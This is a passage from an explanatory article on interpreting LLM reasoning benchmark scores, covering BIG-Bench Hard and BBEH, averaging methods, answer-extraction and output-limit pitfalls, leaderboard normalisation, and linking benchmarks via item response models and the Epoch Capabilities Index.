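| Multi-step arithmetic | 5.5% | 73.0% | +67.5 |
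| Buggy tables | 0.5% | 59.5% | +59.0 |
| Object properties | 0.0% | 56.5% | +56.5 |
| Word sorting | 22.0% | 77.5% | +55.5 |
| Disambiguation QA | 51.7% | 58.3% | +6.6 |
| Linguini | 15.5% | 17.0% | +1.5 |
| SportQA (sports knowledge) | 25.0% | 26.5% | +1.5 |
| Causal understanding | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0.0 |
| NYCC (cartoon captions) | 23.0% | 16.0% | −7.0 |
| SARC triples | 38.5% | 24.0% | −14.5 |

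The reasoning model did far better at counting, planning and arithmetic, but no better at humour, sarcasm or judging causes. With 200 questions per task, its seven-point lower score on captions could be due to chance, but its lower score on sarcasm is too far behind for chance to be a likely explanation.

One explanation is that step-by-step reasoning helps when there is a procedure to follow, such as counting a long list one item at a time. There is no such procedure for deciding which caption is funniest, and thinking about a joke for longer may not improve the choice. Developers also train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and a program can't check whether a joke is funny.

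This doesn't explain the results on Linguini and SportQA. Linguini's linguistics puzzles have definite answers and require careful inference, but o3-mini gained almost nothing on them. Questions about sport depend heavily on knowledge, which extra reasoning can't supply. Size may be part of the reason, since o3-mini is smaller than GPT-4o and probably contains less knowledge about the world. Because the two models differ in more than reasoning, comparing them can't isolate its effect. A better test would run one model with different amounts of reasoning and see which task scores improve.

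The answer keys may also limit the scores on the softer tasks. Sarcasm labels in the SARC data come from the people who wrote the comments, and a reader who sees only the text can't always tell what they intended. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) reprints a question from the causal task that raises a related problem. Jim, Carol, Bob and Nancy share an electrical circuit, and the breaker fails if three lamps are on at once. Jim isn't supposed to use his lamp on Thursdays, but the others may use theirs. One Thursday, Jim, Carol and Bob turn on their lamps and the breaker fails. The model has to decide whether Jim caused the failure.

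The keyed answer is yes, but "ambiguous" is also an option, and it is defensible because Jim's lamp contributed no more than the other two. In one of eight attempts at the question, Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered yes after reasoning about what most people would say. In another, it answered no without explanation. A model that scores 54% on such questions may be bad at causal reasoning, or its answers may just differ from the key on how people assign blame.

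As with BBH, individual task scores are more useful than the average to someone choosing a model for an agent. A model could get much better at tracking objects and following long procedures while its overall score stayed low because it did poorly on the tasks about jokes and sport.

### Bias from the reference models

If designers revise a test until certain models fail it, the test will tend to contain whatever those models are bad at. Suppose models A and B each score 80% on half of all possible tasks and 50% on the other half, and A's weak tasks are unrelated to B's. If the designers keep only the tasks on which A scores below 70%, A will average 50% on the finished test and B will average 65%, a 15-point gap between two equally good models.

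This makes comparisons between the reference models and other models unfair. The bias may extend to related models, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. Gemini 2.0 Flash is closely related to the thinking model that Kazemi and colleagues used, and it still had the highest score among general-purpose models, although its lead might have been larger on a neutral test.

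The bias is probably smaller than in my example would suggest for a test that selects single questions, because the team revised whole tasks.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard also added difficulties that are hard for models in general, such as long inputs. Measuring the bias from revising tasks against one developer's models would require a comparison, such as a second set of tasks revised against another developer's models. A successor's designers could reduce this bias by using reference models from several companies and leaving those models out of the ranking.

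The procedure also lets faulty tasks through. If the answer key were wrong on 35% of a task's questions, even a perfect model would score only about 65%, and the task would pass the 70% rule without any revision. When a program generates a task, it can also calculate the answers, which gives some protection against a faulty key. Tasks that rely on human judgement lack this protection, and they are the ones on which o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o.

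### Answers that run out of space

Some models scored below chance on BBEH tasks, which should rarely happen if a model always gives an answer. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored about 6% on the shuffled objects task, where random guessing would get about 14%. Kazemi and colleagues explain that in such cases the models often reached their output limit before giving an answer. The marking program looks for a phrase such as "The answer is:" and compares the text after it with the answer key. If the phrase is missing, the program marks the question wrong.

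A score is therefore the share of questions on which the model gives a readable answer, multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. A model could score 6% by finishing 6% of the questions and getting them all right, or by finishing 40% and getting 15% of those right. In the first case the model reasons very well but at too much length, and in the second it is more or less guessing.

Figures from Seddik and Fard make it possible to separate the two. To study how models represent their reasoning internally, they ran five open models on all 23 tasks with BBEH's own prompt. The fourth column is the second column divided by the share of outputs from which the program could extract an answer.

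| Model | Correct | No answer extracted | Correct among extracted answers | Median output in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.9% | 42.9% | 14% | 2,076 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% | 2,091 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 34.9% | 26% | 7,458 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 49.6% | 40% | 17,043 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 58.3% | 46% | 19,316 |

Llama-3.3 70B comes first by the usual score, slightly ahead of GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. But the scoring program found no answer in 58% of GPT-OSS's outputs. In the outputs where it did find one, GPT-OSS was right more than twice as often as Llama.

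GPT-OSS's true score would be 19% if it had failed every question it left unanswered, and 46% if it had done as well on those as on the questions it finished. The 46% is probably too high, because the questions that a model finishes tend to be the easier ones. The range between the two figures is so wide that the reported score is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

Output length is the most likely cause for the reasoning models, since the two with the longest outputs also have the most missing answers. If it explains most of GPT-OSS's failures, then more than half of its outputs hit the length limit, and the limit must have been close to the median of 19,000 characters. That is around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which is low for a reasoning model on problems of this length. Some failures may have other causes, such as an answer in a format that the program doesn't recognise.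 The two Llama models have very different failure rates but almost the same median length. Output length could still explain the difference, because the smaller model may have produced many very long outputs without raising its median.

Seddik and Fard's figures also cast some doubt on the original results. They compared their headline scores with the BBEH paper's for two of the five models, Llama-3.1 8B and the distilled version of DeepSeek R1, and found differences of less than a point. Their own runs were missing 43% and 35% of answers, respectively, so the original scores for these models may include many missing answers too.

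When long-winded reasoning models run under a tight output limit, their BBEH scores depend heavily on that limit. It hardly affects the score of a model like Llama-3.3 70B, which nearly always finishes. A ranking that includes both kinds of model therefore partly reflects how briefly each one answers. A tester can check this by raising the limit and rerunning the unanswered questions. If the missing answers appear and most are right, the limit was lowering the score.

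Running out of tokens can be a weakness in an agent, where every token takes time and costs money. But the tester chooses the token limit in a benchmark run, and the agent's limit in actual use may be very different.

### Independent checks and later scores

Inspect Evals reran GPT-4o on the full benchmark in August 2025. Its score on each task was within five points of the original, except on zebra puzzles, in which the model works out who owns what from a list of clues. There it scored 24% instead of 32%. The headline score rose from 6.0% to 7.9%, even though GPT-4o got slightly fewer questions right overall, because this average is very sensitive to tiny changes on tasks where a model scores near zero. On BBEH Mini, GPT-4o scored 22.4% in the rerun and 23.5% in the original.

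This is good evidence that others can reproduce the scores of a model that gives fairly short answers. It isn't evidence that the answer key is right, because a wrong key would give the same result both times. Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of BBEH's questions. The project's GitHub page records eight issues that users raised and two changes that the team accepted, but these counts don't show how many questions had errors. An auditor could check the key with the methods used on BBH.

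Results for the best models of 2026 are also scarce. *SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on training models for general reasoning, reports that strong reasoning models such as Gemini and o3 score 50%. That figure is close to o3-mini's share of correct answers in 2025 and may not come from a new test. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes the strongest models' scores as modest.

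That description was already out of date. By May 2026, LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, listed 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model small enough to run on a single powerful computer. The site listed only nine models, all with scores reported by their developers. Today's leading models are much stronger and would probably score higher, but nobody can use BBEH to choose between them until someone tests them under the same conditions. At the low end, *ReSyn* (2026) reports that a model of about seven billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives each task's most common answer.

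## Reading a reported score: average, subset, prompt and output limit

DeepSeek R1 has two published scores on BBEH, 6.8 and 34.9, and both are correct. Kazemi and colleagues calculated them from the same 4,520 answers, using different averages. A score can also depend on which questions the tester used, what the prompt contained, whether the model could reason before answering, and how a program extracted the answer from the model's output. These details are often only in an appendix.

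This table lists nine things to find out before comparing two scores, with a sign that someone has made a mistake.

| What to find out | Possible sign of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Version: BBH or BBEH, and a base model or one tuned to follow instructions | Two reports on "the same" model differ by ten points or more |
| Subset: all the questions, BBEH Mini or selected tasks | Every task score on BBEH is a multiple of 5%, because Mini has 20 questions per task |
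| Averaging rule | An older model that appears in both sources has very different scores in them |
| Worked examples in the prompt | A base model does badly because nothing showed it the answer format |
| Thinking on or off | A new model gains far more on counting and arithmetic than on humour |
| Tools | Scores on tasks that a short program can solve are nearly perfect, and the rest are ordinary |
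| Output limit | Scores fall below chance, or many outputs stop in mid-sentence |
| Answer extraction | A model scores near zero on an easy test and well on a harder one of the same kind |
| Who ran the test | Nobody else gets close to the developer's score |

These signs are only reasons to look more closely. For example, a developer may get the best score simply because it knows which settings suit its model.

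### Two averages of the same answers

The micro average is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. R1 got about 1,577 of the 4,520 right, which is 34.9%. Since nearly all BBEH tasks have the same number of questions, the plain average of the task scores is close to that, at 35.2%.

BBEH's headline score is the adjusted harmonic mean. If a₁ to a₂₃ are the task accuracies in percent, the formula is

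H = 23 / [1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(a₂₃ + 1)].

Kazemi and colleagues add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when a score is zero. They don't subtract it at the end, so a model that gets every question wrong scores 1.

A low task score has a large reciprocal, which lowers the result. R1 scored 75.5% on the board game task, which adds 1/76.5, or 0.013, to the sum in the brackets. It scored zero on two tasks, object properties and temporal sequences, and each adds 1. The sum is 3.365, and 23 divided by 3.365 is 6.8. The two zeros make up about 59% of the sum. A third task, geometric shapes, makes up another 12% because R1 scored only 1.5% on it, and the remaining 20 tasks account for the other 29%.

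Changing R1's results on paper shows how differently the two averages respond.

| Change to R1's results | Micro average | Headline score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| One more correct answer on temporal sequences | 34.9% | 7.6 |
| Both zero scores rise to 10% | 35.8% | 14.9 |
| The four best tasks rise to 100% | 39.4% | 6.9 |

Raising R1's two task scores of zero to 10% would take 40 more correct answers and more than double its headline score, while perfect scores on its four best tasks would take 206 more and hardly change the headline score.

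### For and against the harmonic mean

Kazemi and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because people use the same model for many kinds of work, so the model should be competent at all of them. A micro average can be high even when a model does very well on a few tasks and fails others.

A model's average on BBH can rise because of gains on only a few subtasks. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write extra weights into Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve six of BBH's subtasks. The model's average rose from 19.95 to 41.05, above the 35 scored by a sibling model with nearly five times as many parameters. Its scores on the other 18 subtasks did not change, and Rivadeneira Quintero notes that the additions don't make the model better in general.

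A harmonic mean would rise much less after such a narrow improvement. Suppose a model scores 20% on every task and then improves to 100% on a quarter of them. Its micro average doubles from 20% to 40%, but its adjusted harmonic mean rises only from 21 to 26.

The main argument against the harmonic mean is that a few tasks can decide the result. R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on 16 of the 23 tasks and tied on one, and its micro average was 11 points higher. But Gemini had the higher harmonic mean, 9.8 against 6.8. R1 scored zero on two tasks, and Gemini got only three questions right on one of them and one on the other. If R1 had matched those four correct answers, its harmonic mean would have been 9.5.

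A score of zero may also have little to do with reasoning. R1 scored zero on object properties, below the 1.6% expected from guessing, so it may have reached its output limit before answering. If so, the headline score makes a problem with output length look like a general weakness.

The size of the added constant also affects the ranking. If Kazemi and colleagues had added 5 instead of 1, R1 and Gemini would both have scored about 18. There is no strong reason to prefer 1 to 5, so a ranking that depends on the choice isn't very meaningful.

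The micro average is better for comparing models, because it is simply the share of all questions answered correctly and a handful of answers can't change it much. A harmonic mean far below the micro average, as with R1, is a sign that some task scores are near zero. For o3-mini, the harmonic mean (44.8%) is much closer to the micro average (54.2%), and the lowest task score is 16%. When choosing a model for an agent, it helps to check whether the agent will need the skills tested by the tasks with near-zero scores.

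### Which number to set against Gemma 4's 74.4%

The two averages are easy to mix up, as the scores for Google's Gemma models show. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, Kazemi and colleagues report a headline score of 4.9 and a micro average of 18.8%. Google DeepMind's model card for the newer Gemma 4 lists 19.3% for the same model and 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, without specifying which average it uses.

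Gemma 4 31B's 74.4% on BBEH is a micro average, so the right comparison is with o3-mini's micro average of 54.2%, which makes the lead about 20 points. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026) labels the row "micro avg", and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also specifies the micro average for BBEH. Using o3-mini's 44.8, the best original result a reader would find for BBEH, would overstate the lead at almost 30 points.

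Even without these labels, the older models would have settled the question.

| Model | Headline score, BBEH paper | Micro average, BBEH paper | Score in Google's Gemma reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.4 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.9 | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | 44.8 | 54.2% | not listed |
| Gemma 4 12B | not listed | not listed | 53.0% |
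| Gemma 4 31B | not listed | not listed | 74.4% |

Three of the four older Gemma models have the same micro average in both places, and no model's average is close to its headline score. The half-point difference for Gemma 3 27B is about 23 questions and could come from a second run.

Comparing scores that use different averages can also reverse a ranking. Gemma 4 12B's 53.0% looks better than o3-mini's 44.8%, but Gemma is slightly behind when both scores are micro averages.

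Converting Gemma 4 31B's micro average of 74.4% into a headline score requires its results on each task. A model that scored 74.4% on every task would have a headline score of 75.4. If it got about 17 tasks completely right and almost everything else wrong, its headline score would be about 4. The actual score is probably much closer to 75.4, but we can't tell from the micro average alone.

LLM Stats mixes the two averages on its BBEH page. It describes the best models as achieving "only 9.8-44.8% average accuracy" and then lists Gemma 4 31B as the leader with 0.744. Kazemi and colleagues make a similar mistake in their paper. They refer to the table of headline scores but give the score for random guessing as 8.4%, which is the micro average, instead of the table's 2.4.

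Readers can make this mistake with BBEH Mini too, because Kazemi and colleagues recommend the micro average for it and the harmonic mean for the full set. Inspect Evals does the same. With these averages, R1 scores 37.2 on Mini and 6.8 on the full set, although its micro average on the full set is only about two points below its Mini score.

### What a BBH score can mean

BBH scores differ mainly because testers obtain and mark answers differently. Model developers commonly have the model write out its reasoning and answer, often but not always after three worked examples. Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 report gives a score of 77.7% for the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has only learned to continue text, and in another table gives 87.6% for the version tuned to follow instructions. Only the base model's prompt contained worked examples, which included reasoning.

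The gap between base and tuned scores varies too much across models for a fixed correction to convert one into the other. The tuned version of Gemma 3 4B scored 21 points higher than its base model, while the two versions of the older Gemma 2 27B were only 0.1 points apart. Each pair differs in both model and prompt, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the examples in the prompt.

The Open LLM Leaderboard included three examples in the prompt, according to EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations*, and counted the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability. A model therefore can't lose points for its wording or for reaching an output limit. But it also can't write out its reasoning before answering, so the score may be far too low for a model that depends on doing so. The method covers only 24 of the 27 subtasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), because the other three,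 which include sorting a list of words, have no answer options.

The leaderboard then corrected the scores for guessing. In a forum thread, its team explained the formula to the user Ilyasch2, in *Raw results to normalized results*:

corrected score = (raw score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The chance score is one divided by the number of options. A raw score of 55% becomes 10% on a task with two options and 52% on a task with 18. The leaderboard rescaled every subtask score this way and averaged the results.

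Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* shows how correcting for guessing can change a ranking. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. Both two-option scores are about what guessing would get, and after the correction A averages about 2 and B averages 5.

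The correction for random guessing makes scores look much lower than people expect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an official leaderboard score of 34.89 on BBH. Random guessing averages a little under 30% across the 24 subtasks, so the model's raw accuracy is roughly 54%. A reader who compared 34.89 with another model's raw score could mistake the correction for a difference of almost 20 points in ability.

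People who test their own models can easily make this mistake. The leaderboard's team said in *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?* that it corrected scores only for display, so running the same testing program independently gives raw scores. One of these raw scores has a confusing name, "acc_norm". The "norm" refers to an adjustment for the length of the answer options, not for guessing. Code that a user posted in *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* starts from this score and then corrects it for chance.

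### Correct answers that counted as wrong

A marking program has to find the answer in a model's written response. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's first Gemini models with OpenAI's. Its BBH test used the standard prompt, with three worked examples that each ended in "So the answer is" followed by the answer. The marking program looked for exactly those words, so some models got no credit when they gave the right option in other words, such as "answer: (B)".

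Akter and colleagues noticed this by reading the outputs. For multiple-choice tasks, they changed the program to take the last word of the output as the answer. This is fairer to models that don't copy the phrase, but it can also fail, for instance when a model adds a comment after its answer.

Akter and colleagues also counted questions as wrong when Google's service blocked them. Gemini Pro scored 65.6% on BBH and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71.0%, but the service blocked 171 questions, or 68.4%, of the task about judging logical arguments, apparently because of its content filter. Those questions were worth up to 2.6 points of Gemini Pro's overall score, nearly half of the gap between the two models. Counting them as wrong makes sense for someone who will use the same service, but it is misleading as a measure of how well the model reasons.

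A similar fault affected GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face explains that the test treated a colon as the end of a model's answer, which cut off the answers of models that wrote at length. Some models scored zero as a result and later did well on much harder mathematics problems.

The best check for all of these faults is to read 20 or 30 outputs that the program marked wrong. If the published results don't include outputs, the next best check is the number of unanswered questions. BBEH results rarely include even that, although more than half of a model's outputs can lack an answer.

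### Thinking, tools and default settings

Gemma 4 can reason at length before it answers, and Google DeepMind used this thinking mode for the scores in its report. The model card labels Gemma 3 27B "no think". The rise on BBEH from 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B to 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B therefore reflects both a better model and much more reasoning per question. Running Gemma 4 31B with thinking off would show how much each contributed.

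Someone trying to reproduce the 74.4% could easily get a much lower score by accident. The example code on the model card turns thinking off and limits the output to 1,024 tokens. Those settings are reasonable for the card's example prompt, a request for a short joke, but many BBEH questions need far more tokens. The model card on the base model's page also shows the tuned version's scores, so a tester could download the wrong model.

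Tools can make a similar difference. With a search tool, Gemma 4 31B's score on Humanity's Last Exam rises from 19.5% to 26.5%. Google DeepMind labels both scores and marks a mathematics test as "no tools", but the BBEH row has no such label. The model probably had no tools there either, but the label matters because a code tool would help on several BBEH tasks.

### Who ran the test

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard after its researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores. Papers and announcements often came without code, and many used prompts or settings chosen to maximize a model's score. In its Gemma 3 report, Google DeepMind avoids direct comparisons with other companies' models on standard benchmarks because those companies often use their own settings, and it advises readers to consult independent leaderboards.

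Scores can be very stable when the settings are fixed. Rivadeneira Quintero compared three BBH results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 34.89 from the leaderboard, 34.98 from the standard testing program and 35.01 from his own. If two reports on the same model differ by ten points, different settings are therefore a much more likely cause than chance.

An independent website helps only if it keeps different kinds of scores apart. LLM Reference, which collects benchmark results, ranks raw multiple-choice scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard in the same BBH list as scores from written answers. The site explains in its notes how each score was produced, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will miss this. For example, it lists Hermes 3 70B at 67.56% and notes that this is the raw accuracy, not the leaderboard's corrected score.

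If the settings behind two BBEH scores remain unclear, it may be quicker to run both models on BBEH Mini than to keep looking for them. Mini has 460 questions, so when scores are around 50%, a gap of more than about six or seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. Confirming a smaller gap requires the full benchmark.

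## Linking scores from different versions

When BBEH came out, leading models scored about 90% on BBH, and the best of them scored about 45% on BBEH. The scores differ because BBEH is harder, so neither the difference nor the ratio between them measures a change in the models' ability to reason. A trend line that joined BBH scores up to 2024 to BBEH scores from 2025 would show a sharp drop where the test changed, even if every new model was better than the last.

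The 45% is also a harmonic mean, while BBH scores are ordinary averages. Using the same average for both wouldn't make the scores comparable, because a percentage depends on the questions as well as the model. Linking separates these two effects by using questions or models that the tests share to place their scores on one scale. Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task in BBH, so linking BBH to BBEH requires models tested on both.

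### Eight models that took both tests

The simplest way to link two tests is to run the same models on both. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for eight small Google models. The two sizes in a T5Gemma name are those of the part that reads the input and the part that writes the output.

| Model | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| T5Gemma 2 270M-270M | 34.6% | 3.5% |
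| Gemma 3 1B | 36.3% | 7.2% |
| T5Gemma 2B-2B | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| T5Gemma 2 1B-1B | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 71.7% | 8.7% |
| T5Gemma 2 4B-4B | 75.0% | 10.4% |
| T5Gemma 9B-9B | 80.4% | 10.6% |

The rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are, with 1 meaning identical. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four of the eight models have the same rank on both tests, two move by one place and two move by two places. The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/504, or 0.88.

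Three of the 28 pairs of models change order between BBH and BBEH. Gemma 3 4B beats T5Gemma 2B-2B by 13.5 points on BBH but scores 0.4 points lower on BBEH, a gap small enough to be chance. The models in the other two pairs are also nearly tied on one of the tests, so in no pair does one model clearly lead on BBH and the other clearly lead on BBEH.

The larger problem is a floor effect. The eight models' scores span 70 points on BBH but only nine on BBEH, where random guessing scores about 8.4%. Four of the models scored below that, and the best scored about two points above it. Small differences at this level may mostly reflect how often a model gives a readable answer.

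The eight models show that models weak on BBH are also weak on BBEH, but they can't support a conversion table. All eight come from one developer, and Zhang and colleagues built the three T5Gemma 2 models from the three Gemma 3 models among them. Even if the eight models were unrelated, a correlation of 0.88 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1.

None of the eight models scored above 81% on BBH, and extrapolating from them to higher BBH scores would give the wrong results. Google reports that Gemma 3 27B scored 87.6% on BBH and 19.3% on BBEH. Its BBH score is seven points higher than T5Gemma 9B-9B's, but its BBEH score is nearly twice as high. BBH scores start to approach the maximum at about the level of ability where BBEH starts to separate models.

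### Two BBEH scores for Gemma 3 4B

Kazemi and colleagues give Gemma 3 4B 11.0% on BBEH, while Zhang and colleagues give it 8.7%. The choice of average doesn't explain the difference, because the model's harmonic mean is only 3.4. Zhang and colleagues say they followed the Gemma 3 evaluation, but Google's Gemma 3 report also gives 11.0%. The model's BBH scores in the two Google papers are within a point of each other.

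One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues used BBEH Mini, which has 460 questions. Seven of their eight BBEH scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 460, rounded to one decimal place. For example, 40 correct answers give 8.7%. If the scores came from a test of a different size, only about half of them would be expected to match. The eighth score, 10.6%, doesn't match, since 48 correct answers give 10.4% and 49 give 10.7%, so the evidence for BBEH Mini is not conclusive.

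On Mini, a 2.3-point gap between two runs could easily be chance, and Gemma 3 4B would have answered two fewer questions correctly than T5Gemma 2B-2B. A tighter output limit could also explain the lower score, since it would affect BBEH more than BBH.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

An item response model can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the idea to education, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In its original form, the model works with individual questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to whole benchmarks:

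score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which keeps scores between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b(C_m − D_b), where the left side is the log-odds of the score.

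Suppose model X scores 73% on an old test and model Z scores 50% on a new one. Only model Y has taken both, scoring 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. For simplicity, both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

1. On the old test, X has log-odds of ln(0.73/0.27), or 1.0, and Y has 2.0. These are their capabilities.
2. Y's log-odds on the new test are −1.0, so the new test's difficulty is one unit above Y's capability, at 3.0.
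3. Z scores 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 3.0.

Z is therefore two units more capable than X, although its score is 23 percentage points lower. The formula predicts that Z would score about 95% on the old test and X about 12% on the new one.

One shared model isn't enough in practice, because it can't determine the new test's slope. Z's capability would be 4.0 if the slope were 0.5 and 2.5 if it were 2. A second shared model with a different capability would determine the slope.

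The shared models also need scores well away from 0% and 100%. If Y had scored 98% on the old test, an error of one point could change its estimated capability by 0.7 units, compared with 0.04 units at 50%. This makes BBH and BBEH harder to link, because the models that BBEH separates best score close to BBH's ceiling.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, at 0. They also fixed its slope at 1.

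The S-shaped curve matters little, since a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about equally well. Ho and colleagues are less confident about the newest and hardest tests, whose difficulty they have probably overestimated because most models still score near zero on them. Their 38 benchmarks included BBH but not BBEH.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists 59 benchmarks, the index covers 264 models. The list still includes BBH, using developer-reported scores, but not BBEH.

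Epoch AI's index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch's *FAQ*, absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. A model's score can shift when Epoch adds results for other models.

Percentages don't have this property, as Epoch AI shows with two benchmarks of the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI 0.21. A model that improves from 145 to 150 on the index should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. Anyone who compared the two gains directly would think the model had improved much more at ARC-AGI's puzzles.

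Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0. If a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, it also makes the highest achievable score count as 1. This matters for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, because the first version had errors in 43% of the questions in its three lower tiers.

FrontierMath also has two versions in one index. Epoch AI treats the old and corrected versions as separate benchmarks and, if a model has taken both, uses only its score on the corrected one. Models that took both versions therefore don't link them directly. Other benchmarks link them, for example when a model with only an old score and a model with only a new score have both taken the same benchmark. Epoch AI doesn't give a reason on that page, but using both scores would probably give FrontierMath too much weight, a problem Ho and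 colleagues describe for any benchmark split in two.

In 2026, a Bayesian method replaced the index's original fitting method. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Each model now gets a range with a 90% chance of containing its true score, if the formula's assumptions hold. The two models with fixed scores have no range, because the scale measures every other model relative to them.

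A table from Epoch AI shows how wide these ranges can be. Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, with a range of 158 to 169, and GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, with a range of 156 to 166. The table probably comes from the older method, because it gives GPT-5 a range too. Some of the uncertainty is about the whole scale and affects all models alike, so two models with overlapping ranges aren't necessarily tied.

### A rough place for BBEH on the index

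Two models with known scores are enough to estimate roughly where BBEH would fall on this scale. The same Epoch table lists o3-mini at 141.4. o3-mini's micro average on BBEH is 54.2%, or 50% after correcting for guessing, so BBEH's difficulty should be about 141.

GPT-4o is at 129.3 on the index and scored about 23% on BBEH Mini, or 16% after the correction. The corrected score corresponds to log-odds of −1.66. GPT-4o is about 12 index points below BBEH's difficulty, so the slope is about 0.14 per index point.

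On this estimate, Gemma 4 31B's 74.4% on BBEH corresponds to an index score of about 148. The Epoch table lists that model without a score, so there is nothing to compare this figure with. Claude Fable 5 would score about 94% on BBEH, and would still score about 84% if BBEH's slope were as shallow as WeirdML's.

These figures are very uncertain. A curve with two unknowns always fits two models exactly, so the fit can't show whether the curve is right. The range for o3-mini also runs from 139 to 147, and the GPT-4o figures may come from different versions of the model. Still, the estimates suggest that the best models of late 2026 are near BBEH's ceiling, though nobody has published their scores on it.

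### One number for many abilities

The formula assumes that a model's scores depend on one main ability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that it explained an average of 81% of the variation. But the errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

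Such differences can reverse a ranking. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trails by 164 to 167 when the index uses only software engineering benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude are relatively strong at software engineering, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone choosing a model for a coding agent should use the software engineering index.

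BBH measures more than one ability, since Kearns found three substantial factors in its task scores. One response is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which makes it difficult to place both on a single scale. But each added ability requires more overlapping scores to estimate.

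The method also needs enough overlap between tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90% after rescaling. None of the BBEH scores in Zhang and colleagues' table would count towards those four, because the highest is about 2% after correcting for guessing.

With enough overlap, the results don't depend much on any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median estimate of the yearly gain in capability was 0.54 units, close to the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

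The order of models on a linked scale is more reliable than the distances between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a similar method to estimate how fast AI prices fall for a given level of quality. Removing benchmarks with suspected contamination left the order of the models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it changed the estimated fall in prices, originally 0.73 log points a year, by 0.49. A linked BBH–BBEH scale could likewise rank models correctly but give very inaccurate estimates of how much they had improved.

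### Anthropic's version of the index

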